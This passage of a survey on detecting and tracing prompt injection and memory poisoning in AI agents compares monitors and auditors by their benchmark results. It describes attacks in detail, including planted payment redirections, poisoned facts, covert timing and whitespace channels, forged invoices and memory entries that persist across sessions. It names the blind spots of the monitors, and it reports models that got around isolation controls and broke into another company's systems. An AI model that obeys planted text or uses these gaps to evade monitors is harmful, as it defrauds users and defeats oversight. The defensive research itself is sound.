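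The same problem affects servers that the operator has approved for every task. Some of these servers accept uploads, and an attacker can put the key to their own account in the planted text. Argus's built-in list of sensitive files covers credentials and keys, so an agent could send private source code to an approved server without becoming tainted, unless the operator had added the code to the list.

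When an agent uses a remote service, what an action does may be specified only in the body of one encrypted request. For example, if an agent pays an invoice through a bank's web service and planted text replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's, the agent still connects to the bank and sends one request. That request is probably the same length as the legitimate one if the two account numbers are equally long. A probe on the encryption library could capture the account number, but the monitor would still need the correct number to compare it with.

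Finally, an attacker can poison a fact that the agent relies on. Suppose a company tells its agent to order from the cheaper of two suppliers unless that supplier has failed a safety inspection. The attacker edits a web page to say that the cheaper supplier has failed one. The agent orders from the other supplier and takes no extra action. The planted text contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would not detect it. The agent has also followed the company's rule correctly, given what it read.

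### Weak cases on ACE

ACE includes two groups of attacks that work mainly by changing text. One plants references in documents the agent retrieves, and the other manipulates the agent's preferences. The table gives the ten detectors' average AUROC on known attacks.

| Attack | Application | Kernel | Both | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 | 53 | 99 |
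| Manipulated preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 | 29 | 60 |

These are the only groups on which kernel evidence fell below the 0.75 threshold. King and colleagues say that planted references produce no distinctive pattern of system calls because they affect only text.

That explanation is probably a little too strong, because both kernel scores are well above 0.5. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.70 requires *d* to be at least 0.23, so if the scores are accurate, the traces must have differed somewhat. King and colleagues don't explain why. The planted references may have led the agent to open more files, or the detectors may have learned details of these particular attacks, since the training data contained others of the same kind.

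New attacks appear to be harder to detect. These two groups and hostile tool descriptions form one of ACE's held-out families. On that family, the four sequence models given raw system calls scored between 0.448 and 0.538. The model given a summary of each trace scored 0.606, compared with at least 0.75 on each of the other six families.

The ten detectors in the table worked from counts or short summaries of the traces, so their scores don't show that a better detector would also fail. Some of the planted text may have been in the raw traces, which include the beginning of whatever a process reads. But a detector that searched the traces for that text would be inspecting text again, and an attacker could try to evade it by changing the wording.

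King and colleagues also describe three classes of attack that leave no signature in either the system calls or the application-level record:

- A tampered tool returns false content, such as a wrong exchange rate.
- An attacker passes on information through the length of the pauses between calls.
- An attacker hides information in the pattern of spaces in a text.

These attacks leave some traces in the records. The transcript includes the false exchange rate, and the system-call log has timestamps accurate to a microsecond, but neither record shows that the rate is false or that a pause is meaningful. King and colleagues suggest adding sensors that check the content of outputs and the timing of calls. For now, ACE treats sessions with these attacks as harmless, so detectors are not penalized for missing them.

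### Weak cases for Argus

In Argus, Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that work entirely through authorised operations, such as writing incorrect content to a file that the user asked the agent to edit. Argus checks whether a change to a file is authorised, but not what the change contains, so it can't tell a good edit from a harmful one.

Argus also did poorly against many attacks that did go beyond what the user had authorised. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack failed, first without Argus and then with it. Each group has 15 scenarios.

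| Agent's model | Planted in files | Planted in search results | Planted in web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% → 46.7% | 0% → 20.0% | 0% → 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 46.7% | 0% → 33.3% | 0% → 40.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% → 20.0% | 0% → 40.0% | 13.3% → 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

For the first three models, 133 of the 135 attacks succeeded without Argus and 88 succeeded with it. Claude Opus 4.7 differs mainly because it refused nearly all of these attacks itself. Argus did much better when the planted text contained instructions to run commands, steal credentials or leak information from software build logs. With each model, at least 73.3% of the attacks in those groups failed.

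According to Kashyap and colleagues, Argus does poorly on the weak groups because they involve reading files, running searches and making web requests, which agents also do in ordinary work. Argus's fixed checks then provide little evidence, and the decision depends on its second language model. In the web scenarios with GLM-5.2, 12 of the 15 attacks succeeded, even though Argus flagged every harmless scenario.

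The test design partly explains these results. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of five runs, so Argus may have stopped many individual attempts. Kashyap and colleagues also used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for all of Argus's second opinions. A stronger model might do better, although it would still have to judge a web address without reading the page it came from.

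However, ORBIT probably understates the problem, because it counts only attacks that leave a particular file or network event. An attack that only slants a summary leaves no such event, so it is not counted. The attacks in the table therefore produce an event that a monitor could in principle recognise, even though they resemble normal work.

### Adding the transcript

Combining system calls with application-level evidence can help in these weak cases. On ACE, this raised the score for planted references from 0.703 to 0.927 and for manipulated preferences from 0.701 to 0.834.

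For planted references, most of the improvement comes from application-level evidence, which scored 0.906 without system calls. Adding system calls raised the score by only 0.021, less than the standard error of either score. This is consistent with King and colleagues' view that the attack happens in the text.

Combining the two kinds of evidence may help detect manipulated preferences, because neither kind reached 0.75 by itself. But this result comes from only 29 malicious sessions, all from a kind of attack the detectors had trained on.

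The application features that the numeric detectors use may also help little against a poisoned fact. These features count signs such as imperative wording and bracketed labels that imitate official messages, like "[System]" or "[Compliance]". A false inspection result written as an ordinary sentence would contain neither. Language models that read the full transcript could notice more, but they too would need a way to check whether the inspection took place.

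Another response is to wait for the harm to appear in later system calls. If someone uses a back door that the agent wrote, the server running the code may start an unexpected shell. Ordinary server monitoring could catch that, but only after the agent's session has ended, and it wouldn't show that planted text was the cause. If the user buys the recommended product, there may be nothing for a computer to record.

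### Checking the evidence behind an action

A more direct approach is to check whether trustworthy evidence supports what the agent is about to do. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on context-aware injection, in which the attacker writes the planted text to fit the task. (This system is separate from Kashyap and colleagues' defence of the same name.) The check runs inside the agent's software and examines tool calls and text instead of system calls.

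Weng and colleagues focus on requests that leave out details the agent has to find, such as "pay my latest electricity bill". The amount and the account number are in the bill, so the agent has to use text that the user didn't write. A rule that allows only the tools needed for the request would permit `send_money`, which the attacker can also use. A rule that treats everything the agent reads as data rather than instructions would prevent the agent from doing what Alice asked in her email, even if the user told it to.

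The auditor starts by trusting the system prompt and the user's request. It extracts three constraints from the request to define the task. As the agent works, the auditor builds a graph that links each action to the text that led to it, and each new piece of text to the action that retrieved it.

Suppose the electricity bill contains a planted note asking for the same amount to go to a second account as a service charge. The auditor handles it in four steps:

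1. When the agent reads the bill, a language model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. It looks for claims that conflict with the task or have no support in the graph. The amount due is benign, while the unexplained service charge is anomalous.
2. When the agent proposes a payment, the auditor traces each argument back to the passages that support it. The regular payment depends only on benign passages. The second payment takes its account number from the planted note.
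3. If an argument depends on an anomalous passage, the auditor checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same value. They don't mention the second account, so the second payment fails.
4. The auditor checks the action against the constraints from the user's request. This stops an action that has support in the text but goes beyond the task. A second payment might pass this check, because the user did ask for a payment.

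The auditor allows an action only if it passes all applicable checks. Otherwise, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint about what to verify. It leaves anomalous passages where the agent can read them. Weng and colleagues tried deleting them, but the agent then completed fewer tasks, because many of these passages were harmless.

The check applies only to actions that change something. A slanted summary or recommendation would presumably get through, because the agent can give it to the user without taking such an action.

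### Results on AgentLure

Weng and colleagues built the AgentLure benchmark, with ten tasks in each of four simulated settings: banking, travel, office work and Slack. They combined each task with eight kinds of attack, giving 320 samples. Some attacks insert a false value into a tool call. Others invent a condition, as in the supplier example, or give the agent biased criteria for choosing between options. The rest use the choice of tool, the order of steps, memory, installed skills or messages from another agent.

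Four people who use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the samples. Two of the researchers then checked them and sent back 23 for redesign. Both the agent and the auditor used GPT-4o mini. The table compares the auditor with some of the other defences tested.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks with a blocked action |
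|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | – |
| Delimiters | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% | – |
| InjecGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 20.0% |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 25.0% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Weng and colleagues' auditor | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 7.5% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 35.0% |

InjecGuard looks for injected instructions in text. ToolFilter restricts the agent to tools the request seems to need, and DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan made from the request. MELON runs the agent a second time with the request masked and compares the tool calls from the two runs. Matching calls suggest that the retrieved text caused them.

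MELON stopped slightly more attacks than the auditor, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with MELON. The auditor had the best balance in the table between stopping attacks and completing tasks, and it increased token use by only 24%. No kind of attack succeeded against it more than 7.5% of the time. It also reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 38.1% to 5.0%.

Although the attack success rate was low with the auditor, the agent completed only 34.1% of its users' tasks under attack, slightly fewer than without any defence. At least 62% of attacked runs therefore achieved neither the attacker's goal nor the user's, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would often have succeeded.

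The false alarm rate is also uncertain. AgentLure has only 40 different tasks, so 7.5% is three tasks, and the true rate could be as high as about 20%. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer agents may resist more of these attacks without help.

Weng and colleagues removed parts of the auditor one at a time. Removing the labelling of passages raised attack success from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the 28.8% with no defence. Removing any other single part raised it to between 7.5% and 11.2%. The auditor therefore depends heavily on a language model's ability to recognise suspicious text, and an attacker would try to defeat that ability.

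To test this, the attack writers revised their attacks with full knowledge of the auditor, including its prompts and its reasons for blocking each earlier attempt. Overall attack success rose only to 5.9%, but the success rate for attacks delivered in another agent's message rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Agents normally pass on claims about what the user wants, so a false claim in such a message looks natural. Each revised attack had only one scored attempt, so an attacker who could keep trying might do better.

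### When the evidence itself is false

One of the rewritten attacks used a forged invoice. The attacker's account number was the only one available to the agent, and the invoice gave a consistent reason to pay it. The auditor found support for every argument and allowed the payment. Weng and colleagues regard this as a limit of their approach, because the auditor checks whether an action follows from a document but not whether the document is genuine.

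If a forged invoice differs from a genuine one only in its account number, and nothing else in the session shows which number is right, then neither the system calls nor the transcript can reveal the fraud. A detector would need information from outside the session. Weng and colleagues suggest digitally signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons with other records. For example, a company could check the invoice against a list of its suppliers' account numbers before its agent paid.

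## Tracing an anomaly back to the content that caused it

An alarm shows that an agent did something unusual, but not why. Suppose an agent asked only to fix a failing test uploads the user's credentials. Planted text is one of several possible causes, and each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| Planted text | Retrieved content or a saved note that calls for the upload |
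| A change of task | A later message in which the user asks for the upload |
| A mistake by the model | A tool call for the upload, with no text in the context that asks for it |
| A tampered tool | An ordinary tool call, then an upload by the tool's own process |
| Unprompted overstepping | Reasoning that treats the upload as a way to finish the user's task |

System calls can expose the tampered tool, but they can be identical in the other four cases, so the investigator also needs the transcript.

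Agents sometimes overstep their limits without any attacker. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI calls these actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

Smaller departures from the user's request are common even without an injection. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 394 steps from 100 agent logs that contained no injection. Its software flagged 38 steps as going beyond the user's request, and a manual check confirmed 25 of them. Treating every flagged step as a sign of poisoning would have produced 38 false alarms.

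After finding hostile text in the context, the investigator still has to connect it to the action, because the agent may have read the text and ignored it.

### Searching backwards

Investigators can record these connections in a graph and search it backwards from the suspicious action. In the credentials example, the upload leads back to the curl process, then to the shell that started it, the tool call that started the shell, and the model output that triggered the call. That output should lead back to some text in the context, and the text to the file or web page it came from.

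Most of these links come from the process tree and from matching system calls to the agent's messages. Linking a decision to a particular text is much harder, because the model processes its whole context before every step. A graph of everything it received would connect each decision to every page and file the agent had read so far. Tracing methods differ mainly in how they narrow down these connections.

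### AgentTracer

AgentTracer uses the reasoning that many agents write before each tool call. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that must download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. The release page contains an instruction to register the attacker's SSH key (a login credential) and clear the agent's working memory. The agent adds the key, fetches the user's emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its memory, continuing the real task between these calls. Two of the four calls take no arguments, so a graph built only from data passed between calls would omit them.

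The investigator starts with one suspicious call, such as the one that cleared the memory. AgentTracer then takes four steps:

1. It searches the logs for matching calls, newest first, and selects the part of the log between the call and the user request that preceded it.
2. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and extracts the material behind each decision, the intended action and the expected result. AgentTracer matches each decision to a successful tool call and links the material to the result.
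3. It works out what the user authorised and marks every link that goes beyond that.
4. It follows the marked links backwards from the suspicious call until there are no earlier ones. If the chain starts with outside content, such as a web page, AgentTracer reports an injection and gives the log line where the content came in. Otherwise it reports none, because the agent may have misunderstood the task.

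A request rarely lists every action a task involves, so AgentTracer sorts actions into 11 classes, such as reading, deleting and sending. For each class, it has notes on which supporting actions are normal and what to check. Suppose the user asks the agent to send an auditor a summary of a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million. The agent is also allowed to find and read the file, but not to send the whole file, choose another recipient or skip the check on the total.

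The user can also let a document fill in details. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the file may supply the payee and the amount, but it can't add a new task.

These rules separate an injection from a mistake that involved no outside content, but they may work less well for overstepping, where an agent does something unauthorised on its own initiative. If the agent first reads a harmless page and mentions it in its reasoning, the chain starts with outside content, so AgentTracer would apparently report an injection.

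Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks from two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs, containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls, from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The table gives the results for 300 attacks from each benchmark.

| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that AgentTracer attributed to injection | 98.7% | 96.0% |
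| Attacks for which it found the exact log line where the planted text came in | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Share of the malicious calls that it recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Share of the recovered calls that were malicious | 91.1% | 96.0% |

On average, AgentTracer found the right log line for 94.17% of the attacks. In a separate test on 100 attacks, it did so for 91%. That fell to 74% when Yao and colleagues linked the calls in time order instead of by the agent's reasoning. It fell to 64% when they simply asked a language model whether each step fitted the request. A detailed account of what the user authorised therefore seems to matter most.

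The test doesn't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly identify a harmless page as the cause. Every traced case was a successful attack, so a program that always answered "injection" would have scored 100% on the first row. In the 100 logs without an injection, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%), but Yao and colleagues didn't run the backward search on those logs.

AgentTracer also needs the agent's written reasoning, which some agents don't record and which may not reflect what actually led to a decision. It traces only as far as tool calls, so it can't show what a hostile script did while running. Yao and colleagues suggest adding system-call records to show this. The logs must also be out of the agent's reach, since an attacker who has the agent clear its memory may want it to delete the logs too.

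### Agent-BOM and AgentArmor

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit graph called Agent-BOM. It covers what the agent has before a session starts, including its tools and long-term memory, and the session's goals, context, reasoning and actions. Each audit rule specifies where to start in the graph, what to look for before and after that point, and which conditions establish a violation.

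The rule for memory and context poisoning starts from a memory write or a piece of context, and reports poisoning if that content came from an untrusted source and a later decision or tool call used it. Hostile text that the agent ignored therefore doesn't count. But the rule also matches correct facts that agents save from web pages and use later, so the auditor still needs a way to tell hostile entries from useful ones.

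Li and colleagues used Agent-BOM to reconstruct four staged attacks on OpenClaw. In one, the attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to memory and later followed it, deleting its own workspace. Agent-BOM linked the deletion to the saved rule and the original message. However, four case studies can't establish Agent-BOM's error rate.

AgentArmor (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds its graph while the agent is running, so it can stop a tool call before the call takes effect. A second language model infers which earlier text led to the choice of tool and which text supplied each argument. For example, if a user asks the agent to email a reminder to some attendees, the choice of the email tool depends on the request, while the addresses may come from a file. Each item in the graph has a trust level, and an item that depends on several others takes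 the lowest level among them.

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 73% to 72%. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, it caught 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and blocked 2% of harmless cases. With GPT-4o mini, it caught 85% of such attacks and blocked 8% of harmless cases.

Yao and colleagues compared AgentTracer with these and other methods on 100 attacks. The table includes the auditor that Weng and colleagues built to check the evidence behind an action.

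| Method | Correct log line | Malicious calls recovered | Recovered calls that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| Weng and colleagues' auditor | 70% | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| Codex, reading the logs directly | 70% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 50.9% | 45.9% |

AgentArmor recovered more of the malicious calls than any other method, but nearly half of the calls it returned were legitimate. These false positives are a bigger problem for reconstructing an attack than for blocking one. The comparison may favour AgentTracer, because Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the other methods from published descriptions.

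### MindGuard

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the link between an anomaly and the content that caused it in the model's attention scores, which are the weights the model gives to earlier tokens as it generates the next one. It looks for poisoned tool descriptions, such as one that tells the agent to read an SSH file before creating a folder. The agent may obey by using a legitimate file-reading tool, without ever running the poisoned tool.

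MindGuard first removes tokens that attract attention whatever their meaning. It then measures how strongly the new tool call depends on the user's request and on each tool description, by adding up the squares of the attention scores. For each tool that the agent did not call, it calculates

influence ratio = weight of that tool's description / (weight of the user's request + weight of the called tool's description)

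If the three weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. A ratio above a chosen threshold marks the call as poisoned and identifies the description responsible.

In the harder of two tests, every context contained a poisoned tool description, but it changed the agent's call in only some cases. MindGuard distinguished the changed calls from the unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.991 across seven model set-ups. When it correctly detected a poisoned call, it identified the tool with the poisoned description at least 95.5% of the time. This is good evidence that attention can be used to separate text that affected a call from text that was merely present, at least for tool descriptions.

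MindGuard needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted commercial model don't normally have. It therefore suits model providers and organisations that run open models themselves.

A signal inside the model may also accompany a decision without causing it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied internal signals that distinguish instructions from data. Changing the model's internal state at the planted text, or just before the action, reduced attack success, while similar changes at random positions had little effect. The paper didn't study attention scores, but its results are a reason to test whether a signal affects the action before treating it as the cause.

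### Rerunning the step

An investigator can test a suspected cause by rerunning the step without it. This is a counterfactual test. The investigator restores the context as it was just before the suspicious call, removes the suspect passage and leaves everything else in place. The tools must be simulated so that the rerun doesn't upload anything. <br>

Because a model's output varies, the investigator has to run both versions several times. If the agent uploads the credentials in 9 of 10 runs with the passage and in none of 10 without it, the passage very probably caused the upload. If it still uploads them in 8 of 10 runs without the passage, the cause is probably something else, such as the model's own judgement.

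*AgentSentry* (2026), which describes a different system from Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry, uses four versions of each step. Each version pairs either the real user request or a neutral substitute with either the original tool result or a cleaned one. If the agent makes the risky call without the user's request but stops making it once the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is probably causing the call.

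But a tool call that depends on retrieved text isn't necessarily an attack. If a user asks an agent to pay a genuine bill and the investigator removes the bill, the agent can't make the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack for this kind of reason. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests more narrowly whether the user's task would still justify the call if the retrieved text could supply facts and values but not direct the agent. Paying the genuine bill passes that test, and an added instruction to pay a second account should fail.

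Rerunning a step also requires the complete saved context and the same model version, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn before anyone investigates.

### A note saved on Monday

If an attack goes through the agent's memory, the evidence is split between sessions. In a case adapted from *MemHarmBench* (2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to organise some imported notes. One contains the false claim that expense summaries should name Harbor Clearing as the payment recipient, and the agent saves this to its memory file as a standing rule. On Thursday, in a new session, the user asks for a routine expense summary. The payment should go to Northstar Travel, but the agent names Harbor Clearing.

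| Session | System calls | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | openat and read on the note, then openat and write on the memory file | The note and the decision to save the rule, but no expense summary |
| Thursday | openat and read on the memory file and the expense records, then openat and write on the summary | The saved rule, the request and the wrong recipient, but not the note |

Neither session contains an unusual system call, so the investigation can start only when somebody notices the wrong name. Rerunning Thursday's session without the saved rule would show that the rule caused the error, but not where the rule came from.

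To get back to the note, the investigator needs three kinds of record:

- Monday's trace and transcript, which the operator must still have on Thursday
- for each memory entry, an identifier, its text, the session and step that wrote it, and the content it came from
- for each session, the identifiers of the memory entries that entered the context.

In a system-call trace, the only link between the two sessions is the memory file. If 40 sessions have written to that file, all 40 are candidates. If the memory is in a remote database, the local trace contains only network connections.

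According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), current agents have no robust way to track where memory entries came from. The paper describes four ways agents write entries. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a general policy of saving useful information, summarise a long conversation, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Summaries are particularly hard to trace because the model can merge the user's words with text from a web page.

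When a chain of unauthorised steps leads back to a memory entry, AgentTracer can search earlier sessions for the call that wrote the entry, build a graph of that session and join it to the later session's graph. Yao and colleagues tested this on 45 cases from *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) and found the right log line in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small to generalise from.

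### How often poisoned memories take effect

It can be easy to get an agent to save a false memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false facts about the user in documents that an assistant read. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that concerned the agent's actions. Dash and colleagues got hostile content into the memories of two agents in about half of their attempts. Existing prompt injection defences only partly covered these attacks.

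A saved memory still has to come back into the context and change what the agent does. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately in *MemoryDojo*. They planted one instruction in a tool result during the first session of a series, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table gives the results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column shows the results when a language model had rewritten the instruction to suit each memory system.

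| Memory system | Instruction saved | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Same, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Most sessions that retrieved the instruction did not obey it, so finding a poisoned entry in a session's context doesn't show that the entry caused an anomaly. A longer history also weakened the attack. When the memory already held about 50 harmless sessions and the tasks were more varied, the agent obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But with Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the series.

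The instruction also spread when an agent that obeyed it saved a record of what it had done, which created a second poisoned entry. With the rewritten instructions, between 20% and 53% of the sessions that retrieved the poison retrieved both an original entry and a later one. Rerunning such a session with only one of the entries removed might change nothing, and the removed entry would be wrongly cleared. In up to 17.5% of the sessions that retrieved the poison, only a later entry came back. An investigator would have to trace that entry to the session that wrote it, and then trace what that session had retrieved to find the original source.

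### Detecting poisoned memory from the logs

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a simple warning sign: an agent reads from memory and then sends data out. The sign appeared in all 289 successful attacks in which the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged memory tool.

Many agents' software adds relevant memories to the context automatically, without a tool call, so the tool-call log has no record of the read. Operators can fix this by logging each retrieval as a separate event, which standard monitoring formats already support. If the memory is in a local file, system calls may reveal some of these reads, because some process has to open the file. But a service that loaded the file hours earlier may not open it again.

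Even with complete logs, the sign is a poor detector, because harmless agents also look up an address in memory and then send an email to it. Across 13 models, Leong found false positive rates between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1 session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. Checking whether the recipient was outside the company flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in the test, and requiring both signs still flagged 45% of them.
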